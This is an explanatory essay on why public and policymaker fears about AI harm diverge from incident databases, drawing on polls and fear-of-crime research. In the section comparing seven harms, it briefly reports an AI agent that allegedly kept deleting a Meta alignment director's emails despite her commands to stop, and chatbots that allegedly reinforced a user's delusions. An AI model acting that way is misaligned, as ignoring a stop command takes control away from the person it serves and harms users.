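# Why public and policymaker perceptions of AI harm diverge from incident evidence

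## Perceived risk, recorded incidents and what fear-of-crime research studies

Pollsters ask samples of the public what they fear from artificial intelligence (AI), and a few organisations collect published accounts of cases in which AI has apparently already hurt someone. The fears and the recorded cases differ in scale and in which harms rank highest. The reasons matter to anyone who has to decide which harms to regulate first. Criminologists have studied the same mismatch for crime since the 1960s, and they supply much of the vocabulary for discussing it.

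In July and August 2024 the Australian Institute of Criminology, a government research body, asked 6,292 internet users in Australia about AI. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes* (Voce, Voce and Morgan, 2026) reports that 51.5% were worried about AI causing them harm, and that 18.7% thought they would probably fall victim to an AI-enabled crime within 12 months. Australia has roughly 21 million adults, so if that 18.7% had been right, and typical of the country, there would have been nearly four million victims in a year. The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known public collections of AI harms, covers the whole world and goes back years. At the end of July 2026 its list had reached number 1618, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

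This comparison is crude because one number counts people and the other counts events. Voce and colleagues think their respondents probably overestimate the danger, as people do with traditional crime. They may be right, but they are arguing by analogy with traditional crime. Their AI questions asked about beliefs and worries, not about what had happened to anyone, so there is no count of Australian victims to compare with the 18.7%.

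### How the two main databases work

An incident database is a public collection of AI incidents, compiled mostly from news reports. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, or allegedly did, though each database uses its own criteria for what counts.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) follow. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors exclude a case if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This rules out ordinary data breaches, such as a company exposing its AI training data through lax access controls. The harm must also be more than an inconvenience. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users normally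 doesn't qualify, while one unjustified account suspension may. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. Dangers that haven't led to an event, such as a theoretical attack on a model demonstrated in a paper, go into a separate category of "issues".

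Entries start as submissions from the public. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people read about a case somewhere and send it in. Human editors then decide whether the case qualifies, but not whether the allegation is true, so the entries' titles often include "reportedly" and "allegedly".

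Each entry stands for one event, however many documents describe it. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the news story and the regulator's notice go under the same entry. But events vary widely in scale, and each adds one to the total. Among the entries that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, one concerns a person in Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a scam that used a relative's cloned voice. Another concerns the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake. Criminologists address the related problem of seriousness with a harm index, a total that weights each type of harm by how serious it is instead of counting every event equally.

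The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the other big database. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so. The two databases treat near misses differently. If a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning scammer, the case counts as an incident in the AIID, but under the OECD's definitions the potential financial loss is only a hazard.

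The OECD's monitor collects its entries automatically from the news. A service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these groups relate to AI, and they go to OpenAI language models. A small model removes the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor and merges those that belong together. The methodology page gives the number of new entries a day as about 10 in one place and 30 in another.

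The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* merges articles into an existing event for only four days, so later coverage of an old case can become a new entry, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. On 3 and 4 October 2026, the live monitor carried separate entries for what looks like the same deepfake video of the Indian actress Janhvi Kapoor.

By then the monitor held about 18,100 entries, roughly eleven times as many as the AIID, but that total includes hazards as well as incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues looked earlier in the year, 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards. A hazard can be no more than a warning. On 4 October the monitor listed a speech by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, as a hazard because he had warned that superintelligent AI could become "super dangerous". Anyone who compares public worry with the OECD's full total is therefore partly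 comparing it with other expressions of worry. The OECD itself fairly describes the product as a "media discourse monitor".

Even a clean count of incidents would be hard to read. Mengesha and colleagues argue that raw counts run together three separate quantities, and the relation between them is roughly this:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × recording rate

Exposure is the amount of contact with AI systems in which harm could occur. The recording rate is the share of harmful events that end up in a given record. Suppose a million people use a chatbot, it harms one in a thousand of them, and one in a hundred of those cases reaches a database. The database gains ten entries. If the number of users doubles, it gains twenty. It also gains twenty if greater interest from journalists doubles the recording rate, even though no more people are harmed. Atherton and McGregor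 tell researchers not to treat the AIID as a complete census of AI harm, and not to use its counts as safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure.

### What surveys of fear measure

"Fear of AI" is also an imprecise phrase. Perceived risk is a person's estimate of how likely a harm is to happen to them or to others. A survey could measure it with a question close to the Australian one, such as "How likely is it that you will be the victim of a crime involving AI in the next 12 months?"

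Worry is an emotional response to a possible harm, and researchers measure it separately from perceived risk. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has a standard question on worry about having one's home broken into. The UK Data Service's *A picture of Crime* reproduces the question and its answers, which range from "very worried" to "not at all worried". A similar question about AI could be "How worried are you about someone using AI to imitate your voice and trick your family?"

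Concern about society is a judgement about the country, which need not involve the respondent's own safety. Respondents to the crime survey say whether crime in the country as a whole has gone up or down over the past few years. An AI version of the question would be "Over the past few years, has the harm that AI does in this country gone up or down?"

In practice, the answers differ from one question to another. For 2013/14 the Office for National Statistics (2015), Britain's statistics agency, reported that 61% of adults thought crime had risen nationally, but only 32% thought it had risen in their own area. Most people have continued to say that national crime is rising even though, as the Office for National Statistics notes, the crime the survey measures has been falling since a peak in 1995. In the Australian data, half the respondents were worried, but under a fifth thought victimisation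 likely. About 15% gave no answer on likelihood, against about 6% on the two worry items, probably because people know whether they are worried but many don't know the odds. Respondents over 50 were less likely than younger ones to think many AI crimes were common in Australia, but more likely than those under 35 to expect that they or someone they knew would be a target.

Specialists also confuse these concepts. Voce and colleagues describe the same set of answers as worry about becoming a victim in one passage and as belief about being a target in another. A headline figure for "fear of AI" means little unless the reader knows which question was asked.

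### Where fear-of-crime research came from

Until the 1960s, governments knew about crime mainly from police records, which depend on somebody calling the police. The US President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice asked the public directly. Its report, *Crime and Its Impact* (1967), drew on three large surveys: Albert Biderman's in Washington, Albert Reiss's in Chicago and Boston, and a national survey of 10,000 households under Philip Ennis. Ennis (1967), in *Criminal Victimization in the United States*, found that victims had left nearly half of the crimes unreported. In the Washington precincts, residents told interviewers of several times as much crime as the police figures showed. Some were so fearful that they stayed at home at night.

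These were the first big victimisation surveys. A victimisation survey asks a sample of the population which harms they suffered during a reference period, often the past 12 months, whether or not they reported them. The prevalence of a harm is the share of people who suffered it at least once in that period. Researchers can compare the survey's estimate with the police count to estimate the dark figure, the part of all harm that never enters official or public records.

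The United States made the method permanent with a National Crime Survey of 72,000 households. The Office of Justice Programs' *1972 National Crime Survey* (2020) traces that survey to the commission's call for such data. Britain followed in 1982 with its own survey. According to the Home Office's *British Crime Survey, 1982* (2006), the main aim was to estimate how many people in England and Wales were victims of selected crimes over a year, but the designers also wanted background on fear of crime. Interviewers first asked screening questions to find out whether anything relevant had happened to the respondent or the household.

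*British Crime Survey* (Hough and Mayhew, 1983) reported a survey of 11,000 people that indicated about four times as many offences of property loss and damage as the official statistics, and about five times as many violent offences. People worried most about burglary and street crime, yet the average household could expect a burglary only once in 40 years. Elderly people were the least likely to suffer violent crime, but 60% of elderly women in inner cities felt "very unsafe" when out on foot after dark. The Office for National Statistics (2017) also found that younger adults were the most likely to be victims of crime and older people the least likely. In the United States, the encyclopedia article *Fear of Crime* reports that 40 to 50% of Americans are afraid to walk alone near home at night, while the yearly chance of becoming a homicide victim is under one in ten thousand.

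People who feared crime did not necessarily misjudge their own risk, even though the average risk was low, because Hough and Mayhew's figures varied widely around that average. The average house suffered a burglary once every 40 years, but inner-city houses suffered one every 13 years, or nearly 8% a year, three times the average.

Victimisation surveys still find a large amount of crime that is missing from official records. The polling firm Roy Morgan (2026), which does the fieldwork for the Australian Cybercrime Survey, reports that 45.1% of 10,593 computer users had experienced cybercrime in the previous 12 months. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Rise in scams* says that only about one victim in ten reports cybercrime to the police or to ReportCyber, the government's online reporting service. Not every survey about crime measures victimisation. In spring 2026 the Council on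 Criminal Justice, a US research organisation, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults on their concerns and perceived risks, and it states that the poll does not measure how many people were victims.

### Four explanations, and where the comparison with crime breaks down

Four explanations could account for the mismatch between worry about AI and the record of AI incidents:

- People misjudge the risk, and think some harms likelier or rarer than they are.
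- The records miss harm, so that worry may reflect real experience that no database holds.
- Worry is about more than personal danger, and a person who expects no harm from AI may still dread what it will do to jobs or elections.
- The past does not measure the future, since a harm that has yet to happen cannot appear in any list of incidents.

These can all be true at once, and the right combination may well differ from one harm to the next. For instance, evidence that people exaggerate the danger of deepfake blackmail would be almost no help in judging whether they exaggerate the danger of losing control of advanced AI.

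The analogy with crime is limited because AI harm has no settled legal definition, whereas police and survey designers can both start from the statutory definition of burglary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, observed that as of July 2025 there was no consensus even on what an AI "incident" is. The OECD's definitions don't settle the question because, as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains, the drafters deliberately let each jurisdiction choose which incidents and hazards to cover. The European Union's AI Act does define a "serious incident", but Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Without an agreed definition, two surveys of "AI harm" conducted in good faith could return very different totals.

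People harmed by AI may also not know that AI was involved. A burglary victim usually knows what has happened, but a job applicant whom a hiring tool has secretly scored and rejected, as one 2026 AIID entry alleges of Eightfold AI, sees only a rejection. Attribution is the judgement that AI played a part in a harm, and how sure the victim or researcher can be of it. People can also wrongly blame AI for a scam that a person carried out by phone from a script. Location tracking was the AI misuse that Australians most expected to affect them or someone they knew, at 45.5%, and Voce and colleagues concede that AI's contribution to the harm is less obvious in this case.

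## Where worry about AI exceeds the record and where it falls short

In Australia, Voce and colleagues asked respondents about 18 misuses of AI, including location tracking. They found that 51.5% worried that AI would cause them harm and 49.7% worried about falling victim to a crime involving AI. Far fewer expected to become victims soon. Only 4.5% strongly agreed that they probably would within 12 months, and another 14.2% agreed. 31.4% disagreed, and most of the rest neither agreed nor disagreed.

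Respondents then judged whether each of the 18 misuses would target "them or someone they know". Location tracking (45.5%) and password cracking (44.5%) ranked highest, followed by fake videos of public figures (38.9%), impersonating the respondent to get money or information from their contacts (38.7%), writing code for hacking (38.5%) and fooling voice or face recognition (37.5%). Revenge pornography made with AI ranked fourteenth, at 31.2%. Using smart home devices to terrorise or gaslight someone ranked last, at 28.1%.

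Public concern falls within a narrow range for AI crimes as different as stock-market manipulation and the grooming of children. One reason may be that people's general unease about AI affects their answers about each harm. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans about 16 concerns in October 2025. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48. General distrust of AI is therefore probably part of the reason 31.2% of Australians expect AI revenge pornography to target them or someone they know.

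In Australia, men expected more AI crime than women did, even for revenge pornography (33.7% against 28.9%). In the United States, the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* found that more women than men were more concerned than excited about AI (55% against 46%). These results are not directly comparable, because the countries differ and Pew asked about feelings rather than likelihood. Among Australians aged 25 to 49, 35.0% of those with children at home expected someone to use AI to pose as a child and groom a real child in their circle, against 26.6% of those without.

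Among respondents over 50, 50.3% expected AI location tracking to target them or someone they know, compared with 37.0% of those under 35. Yet in the larger survey to which the AI questions were added, younger respondents were consistently more likely than older ones to have suffered online abuse, malware and fraud (Australian Institute of Criminology, *Cybercrime in Australia 2024*, 2025). Early British crime surveys found the same combination of high fear and low victimisation among elderly people. But older respondents may have had their children or grandchildren in mind, since the question covered people they know.

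Heavier users of AI were less fearful. Among people who had used more than three kinds of AI app in the past year, 40.5% disagreed that they would probably become victims, compared with 26.4 to 30.2% of lighter users and non-users. "AI app" is a broad term here, because the most common one was a map service such as Google Maps. Voce and colleagues point out that using AI may build confidence, or fear may keep people from using it.

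Voce and colleagues suspect that respondents overestimated the danger. In the larger survey, 47.4% of respondents had suffered some form of cybercrime in the previous 12 months. If AI had played a part in what happened to two in five of those victims, respondents' expectations would have been about right, because about 19% of all respondents would have been victims of AI-enabled crime, almost exactly the share who expected to be. Two in five sounds high for 2024, but any figure would be a guess.

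Reading the 18.7% as a forecast is also a problem because it is the share of people who think victimisation likely, which is different from the average risk that people see. If everyone correctly put their own risk at one in ten, nobody would call it likely, but a tenth would still become victims. The sample came from online panels whose members volunteer to take surveys, so the Institute avoids generalising the results to all Australians.

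### Public worry, expert worry and the polls of 2026

Pew asked American adults and AI experts the same questions in the summer and autumn of 2024. The two groups disagreed most about work, with 56% of the public and 25% of the experts extremely or very concerned that AI would eliminate jobs. The public also worried more about the loss of human connection (57% against 37%). The two groups were equally concerned about bias, at 55% each. The experts worried slightly more than the public about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70% against 66%).

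Asked about themselves, 43% of the public thought AI more likely to harm than to benefit them. Only 15% of the experts did.

The difference between expert and public views is not necessarily public error, because experts' views depend partly on where they work. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. People who build AI for a living also have good reason to expect to benefit from it personally, whether or not other people do.

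Experts worry less about AI than the public does, even though they expect it to do more. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate 71 scenarios, in areas from healthcare to warfare. The experts rated the scenarios as more probable, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups gave similar ratings to criminal use of AI, but differed on AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions.

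American worry has grown since then. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, in which 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55%, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too quick, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A month earlier, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) had found that 71% of 5,119 adults thought AI would make their personal information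 less secure.

British opinion has moved less. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 52% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023.

In all of these countries, how much people worry depends heavily on whether the pollster asks about harm to society or to themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected one on themselves. In Travis M.'s sample, 55% were highly concerned for society and 35% for their own lives. In the same sample, 43% of respondents were more concerned for society than for themselves, while 2.4% were more concerned for themselves.

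The difference is largest for jobs. Although 70% of Americans expected fewer jobs, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a similar gap in Britain, where 69% of workers worried about the economic effects of AI job losses and 38% worried about their own job.

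Many entries in an incident database concern an identifiable victim, such as a woman who lost money or a cyclist hit by a car. It is therefore fairer to compare them with people's worries about themselves than with their worries about society. Using worries about society will roughly double the apparent mismatch on jobs, even before considering any evidence of harm.

### Seven harms compared

The AI Incident Database added 148 entries from May to July 2026, and Atherton sorts them into ten groups:

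- 27 on scams and impersonation
- 25 on political influence
- 19 on false citations and other errors in legal, journalistic and official documents
- 18 on robots, vehicles and other physical systems
- 12 on sexual imagery
- 12 on privacy, identity and reputation
- 11 on chatbots and self-harm, violence or personal relationships
- 11 on AI agents and cybersecurity
- 8 on public-sector power and automated decisions
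- 5 on jobs, pricing and other economic harms

These figures are not frequencies, as Atherton warns, partly because the editors searched some subjects more thoroughly than others. Not all the incidents happened in those three months, and one scam in the batch is dated January 2020.

A count of victims that does not depend on news coverage or public fears would be a useful third kind of evidence, but little of it exists for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute have asked the British public about harms they have encountered, but most pollsters ask only for opinions. The closest substitutes are survey questions about broader categories of harm that AI sometimes causes. For example, the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Cybercrime in Australia 2025* (2026) reports how many of 10,593 computer users had suffered fraud or harassment in the past year, and includes one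 question on deepfakes.

The table shows the three kinds of evidence side by side. The last column is a judgement about how prominent each harm is among people's worries and in the database.

| Harm | Worry | AIID entries added May to July 2026 | Independent measure of frequency | Worry compared with the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Second of 16 concerns in the US (Travis M.); 38.7% of Australians expect AI impersonation to trick their own or an acquaintance's contacts (Voce and colleagues) | 27 | 11.4% of Australian computer users suffered online fraud or a scam in 12 months, with or without AI (Australian Institute of Criminology) | About level: near the top of both |
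| Sexual deepfakes | 31.2% of Australians expect AI revenge pornography to target them or someone they know, 14th of 18 misuses (Voce and colleagues) | 12 | 0.5% of Australian computer users had a fake photo or video made of them in 12 months, sexual or not (Australian Institute of Criminology) | Lower in rank; levels cannot be compared |
| Job loss | 56% of the US public highly concerned (Pew Research Center); 30% of US workers concerned for their own job (Quinnipiac University) | 5, including cases about prices and rents | 22% of UK employers have cut jobs or hiring because of AI (King's College London) | Higher |
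| Chatbot harm to mental health | No direct question; 57% of the US public highly concerned about loss of human connection (Pew Research Center) | 11, including help with planning violence | 5% of US adults say chatbots hurt their happiness, 7% their relationships (Gottfried and colleagues) | Cannot be compared |
| Automated decisions on benefits or hiring | 55% of the US public highly concerned about bias (Pew Research Center) | 8 in the public-sector group, mostly on other matters, and one on scoring job applicants | None in these surveys | Higher |
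| Self-driving vehicles | No direct question; 19% of the US public think AI would drive people better than human drivers do (Pew Research Center) | At least 10 | None in these surveys | Cannot be compared |
| Catastrophe | No direct question; about 80% of US adults want government to put a high priority on keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*) | No group | None possible from past events | Cannot be compared |

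Job loss is the clearest case of worry that exceeds the record, but the record is a poor guide to it. When an employer decides not to replace three departing clerks, the decision does not become a news story about an AI incident. The one layoff case whose title Atherton gives in full concerns an allegation that Meta's AI-assisted process picked out too many employees on protected leave, rather than AI replacing workers. In the King's survey, more than a fifth of British employers, and 29% of large organisations, said they had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI.

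The figure counts firms, so an employer that left one vacancy unfilled counts the same as one that made a thousand people redundant. It therefore doesn't show that the public's fears are justified, but it does show that five database entries in three months are not evidence that few people have lost work.

The comparison for automated decisions has a similar problem. The eight public-sector entries include two wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches and a chat platform's mass ban of users, but contain little about benefits. Worry about bias is also broader than worry about being refused a job or a payment, so the "higher" rating in that row is the least certain in the table.

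Fears and records agree best on scams, which are the largest group in the database and near the top of the American list. The Australian fraud figure shows that the harm behind this fear is real and large, but it doesn't measure AI's share, because it includes shoppers who paid fake online sellers as well as parents who heard cloned voices.

Measuring worry about sexual deepfakes by rank and by level can lead to opposite conclusions about whether people worry too much or too little. By rank, they worry too little. Sexual imagery came fourteenth among the misuses Australians expected, but it is one of the database's ten groups, with 12 entries. The two misuses Australians most expected, location tracking and password cracking, have no group of their own.

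However, the gap between 31.2% and 0.5% makes them seem to worry about it far too much. The 0.5% would still be about 100,000 adults if the sample is typical of Australia. It also excludes anyone under 18, and several of the database's entries concern school pupils, including girls in Tasmania whose classmates reportedly made pornographic images of them. Prevalence studies that ask specifically about sexual deepfakes are a better guide than either figure.

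Some harms hardly appear in the surveys. All 18 Australian misuses are things people might do to others with AI, so the list doesn't cover a chatbot that harms its own user. Travis M.'s 16 concerns include relationships with AI, but not self-harm. The database's recent chatbot entries include a Montreal web developer's suicide, allegedly after ChatGPT conversations in which OpenAI failed to intervene, and a Californian's suicide attempt after GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions.

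Gottfried and colleagues come closer to measuring everyday harm. About half of American adults use chatbots, so the 5% of adults who say chatbots hurt their happiness are roughly one in ten users. That includes people who feel only a little worse, while 8% of adults say chatbots make them happier. Surveys and incident counts can't replace each other, because a survey captures many mild cases of this harm and an incident count captures a few grave ones.

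The vehicle entries vary just as widely, from a robotaxi that strayed onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix to a fatal crash in Texas in which a Tesla driver reportedly said driver assistance was on. To judge whether ten or more entries are a lot, one would need the number of miles driven and human drivers' record on similar roads. The public's low opinion of AI driving doesn't provide that information, and neither does the opinion of the 51% of experts who thought AI would drive better than people.

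People can want AI kept under human control without expecting a catastrophe, much as they support fire regulations without expecting their house to burn down. In the database's closest incident to such a catastrophe, which was small in scale, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

People's worry about society and their confidence in themselves diverge sharply on political misinformation, which is not in the table. Misinformation ranked first among Travis M.'s 16 concerns, and political influence is the database's second-largest group. In the Quinnipiac poll, 56% of Americans were confident they could tell a real video from an AI-generated one. Yet 28% had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated, and that figure excludes anyone who never found out.

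### A worked case: location tracking

AI location tracking was the most feared misuse on the Australian list. In the AI add-on, 45.5% of respondents expected it to target them or someone they know. In the main survey, 2.9% said that someone had stalked or harassed them online in the past 12 months. The first figure is almost sixteen times the second, but this gap is easy to misread as a measure of how much Australians exaggerate the danger.

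The people differ, to begin with. The 2.9% counts respondents who were victims themselves, while the 45.5% covers everyone they know. Suppose that each person has a 2.9% chance of becoming a victim in a year, and that victims are scattered at random. The chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one victim is then

1 − (1 − 0.029)ⁿ

For a respondent and 20 acquaintances, *n* is 21, and the chance that at least one of them is stalked or harassed within the year is about 46%. The respondent could therefore put the odds at about even without exaggerating. Changing this one assumption removes the whole apparent sixteenfold error, although real victims are not distributed at random and the calculation does not involve AI.

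The periods also differ. Respondents judged whether AI tracking would target someone, with no time limit, but the victimisation question covered 12 months. If each year's risk were independent, a group of four would be nearly as likely to include a victim over five years as the group of 21 is in one year.

Finally, the events differ. The 2025 questionnaire item covers using technology to stalk or repeatedly harass someone, including contact from someone the respondent had blocked. A stream of abusive messages would count even if no one was tracked, but a partner secretly installing spyware might come under a separate item on monitoring, to which 1.6% said yes in 2025.

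Voce and colleagues also cite a survey of 5,304 adults by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, in which 16% said someone had electronically tracked their location without consent. Using that figure lowers the ratio from nearly sixteen to under three, before adjusting for acquaintances. The answers to these questions don't show whether AI was involved.

A fair test would compare people's expectations with what they later experience. For example, researchers could ask respondents how likely it is that someone will track their location without consent in the next 12 months, then ask them a year later whether it happened. The Australian Institute of Criminology could do this because it already surveys some respondents again in later years.

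## The view that people misjudge the risk

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that people misjudge the risks. They fear vivid and dreaded harms too much, such as a stranger cloning a child's voice or an AI system escaping human control, and familiar or invisible harms too little, such as a chatbot giving slightly bad medical advice to a great many people. This would explain why public concern is too high for some harms and too low for others, and psychologists have spent fifty years collecting evidence for it. If it is right, a government that bases its priorities on public worry will neglect some of the harms that hurt people most, and better information should bring people's fears closer to the incident evidence.

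### Judging frequency by ease of recall

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They called this the availability heuristic. It often works, because common events leave more examples in memory, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Someone who wonders how many people die by homicide will quickly think of several murders from the news and conclude that there are many. Newspapers seldom report deaths from diabetes, so the same person will recall very few and underestimate the number.

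Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) ran the classic test in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They arranged 41 causes of death in 106 pairs. For each pair, 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, said which cause killed more Americans and how many times more. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%.

Some of the mistakes were very large. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students knew this, and on average they judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

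In a later experiment, 74 students estimated how many Americans died of each cause in a year. The researchers gave one group a starting point of 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents. These are some of that group's average estimates (geometric means, which limit the effect of a few wild guesses):

| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
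| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People make two errors when they estimate how common different causes of death are. The larger one, which has nothing to do with vividness, is that they overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. The other is that, among causes of similar frequency, they give higher estimates for the dramatic ones. These students guessed less than half the true number of homicides, even though homicide is often cited as an overestimated danger. They overestimated it only relative to their guesses for other causes about as common.

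If people also guess too close to the average when they estimate how often AI harms occur, they will seem to overrate rare harms and underrate common ones, even if journalists have not exaggerated the risks.

To find out where the second error came from, Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of a local newspaper from 1975. It reported 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was more common. It reported no deaths from 19 of the causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. The more deaths the newspaper reported from a cause, the more people tended to overestimate it relative to similar causes (the correlations were 0.59 and 0.56 in the two groups). People couldn't correct the bias even after the researchers explained it.

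Textbooks present this result as proof that the news distorts people's sense of risk, but it has not replicated well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles and found only two later studies that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death, one in Germany and one in Switzerland. He classed 22 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. The media gave too much space to dramatic deaths in all three countries, though the German evidence was weak on one of his two measures, and only the original American estimates showed a matching error. Combined, the three sets of estimates were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's estimates as if it did.

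The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. The link was strongest in the Swiss data from Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), a study designed to test recall against feeling as the basis of risk judgements. People do seem to judge risk by recall, but they give more weight to cases among people they know than to cases they see on television.

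Pachur's evidence is limited by small samples, with 45 people in the German one and 85 in the Swiss one. He also compared rankings, which can be correct even when the estimates behind them are far too high or low. Finally, he studied people's estimates of frequency, and he accepts that the media may still affect how concerned they are.

It is also unclear how far the finding applies to AI. Many people know someone who has lost money to a scam, but hardly anyone knows whether a hiring algorithm has rejected a friend, and nobody knows anyone who has lived through an AI catastrophe. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) argues that media coverage matters most for new technologies that people have little personal experience with. If so, people may judge AI scams by what happens to those around them and newer harms mostly by the news.

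### Dread and unfamiliarity

Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 team, and his colleagues later studied what people mean by "risky" by having experts and laypeople rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The experts considered X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier than the laypeople did, and nuclear power and police work much less risky. Many laypeople rated nuclear power as extremely risky while expecting it to kill very few people in an ordinary year, so they were not judging risk by the number of deaths alone.

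Two groups of qualities explained much of the pattern. The first is what Slovic called dread. People fear a hazard more if they can't control it, didn't choose it, and think it could kill many people at once. The second is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new, invisible, slow to show its effects or poorly understood by scientists. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list of these factors that Slovic reviewed, contrasts West Nile virus with air pollution from fine particles. People in some areas feared the virus because it was new, uncertain and widely discussed. Few feared the particles, which had been around for a long time and did more harm than people thought.

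AI has many of the qualities that raise fear. It is new, few people understand how it works, and companies and governments often impose it on people. Using a chatbot at home is more like driving a car, because the user chose to do it and feels in control. The theory therefore predicts that people will worry too much about other people's use of AI and too little about their own.

Some evidence supports the second half of that prediction. Australians who used more AI apps were less worried about AI crime. Yet Voce and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident internet users and frequent users of online platforms were more likely to become victims of cybercrime. Familiarity may reduce people's worry while increasing their exposure.

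But unfamiliarity does not always raise worry. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) reports how concerned Americans were about eight possible results of AI. Almost 40% were "extremely concerned" about fake photos and audio being used to manipulate an election, and another 18% were "very concerned". Just over half were very or extremely concerned about AI-generated calls and messages that trick people into giving up personal information. Under 30% were that concerned about robots that care for the elderly. If worry depended on unfamiliarity alone, robot carers would have ranked above scam calls, because scam calls are common and very few Americans have ever met a robot carer.

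Dread isn't necessarily a mistake either. Suppose one hazard kills 100 people every year and another kills 10,000 people once a century. The expected number of deaths is the same, but someone may reasonably fear the second more because they think losing a whole town at once is worse than losing the same number of people over a century. Dread research is good at predicting what people will fear, but it doesn't by itself show that their fear is mistaken.

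### How one event becomes a public alarm

Individual psychology can't explain why one accident causes years of alarm while a deadlier one is soon forgotten. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) uses a metaphor from communications theory to describe how news of a hazard spreads. The news passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, public agencies and circles of friends, and each strengthens or weakens the signal before passing it on.

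In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice. A reporter picks this case from hundreds of complaints about chatbots that month because the family is suing. The headline names a famous company, which ties the story to existing resentment of big technology firms. Parents discuss it and decide that the danger is real, and a school district bans the product. News coverage of the ban then brings the story to people who missed it the first time.

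Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the topic sounded riskier as they retold it.

Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. The process can also weaken a signal. They noted that the public took little interest in radon gas in homes, smoking or driving without a seat belt, although all three risks were serious and well documented. Officials can also weaken a signal. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes of exposure to the pesticide ethylene dibromide,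 although it knew leaded petrol was also a significant source.

Kasperson and colleagues' account of how society amplifies risk offers plenty of support for the view that the public misjudges AI, but they did not regard amplification as error. They denied that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts. The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody, but it alarmed people partly because those in charge seemed to have managed it badly, which is a sensible lesson to draw from it.

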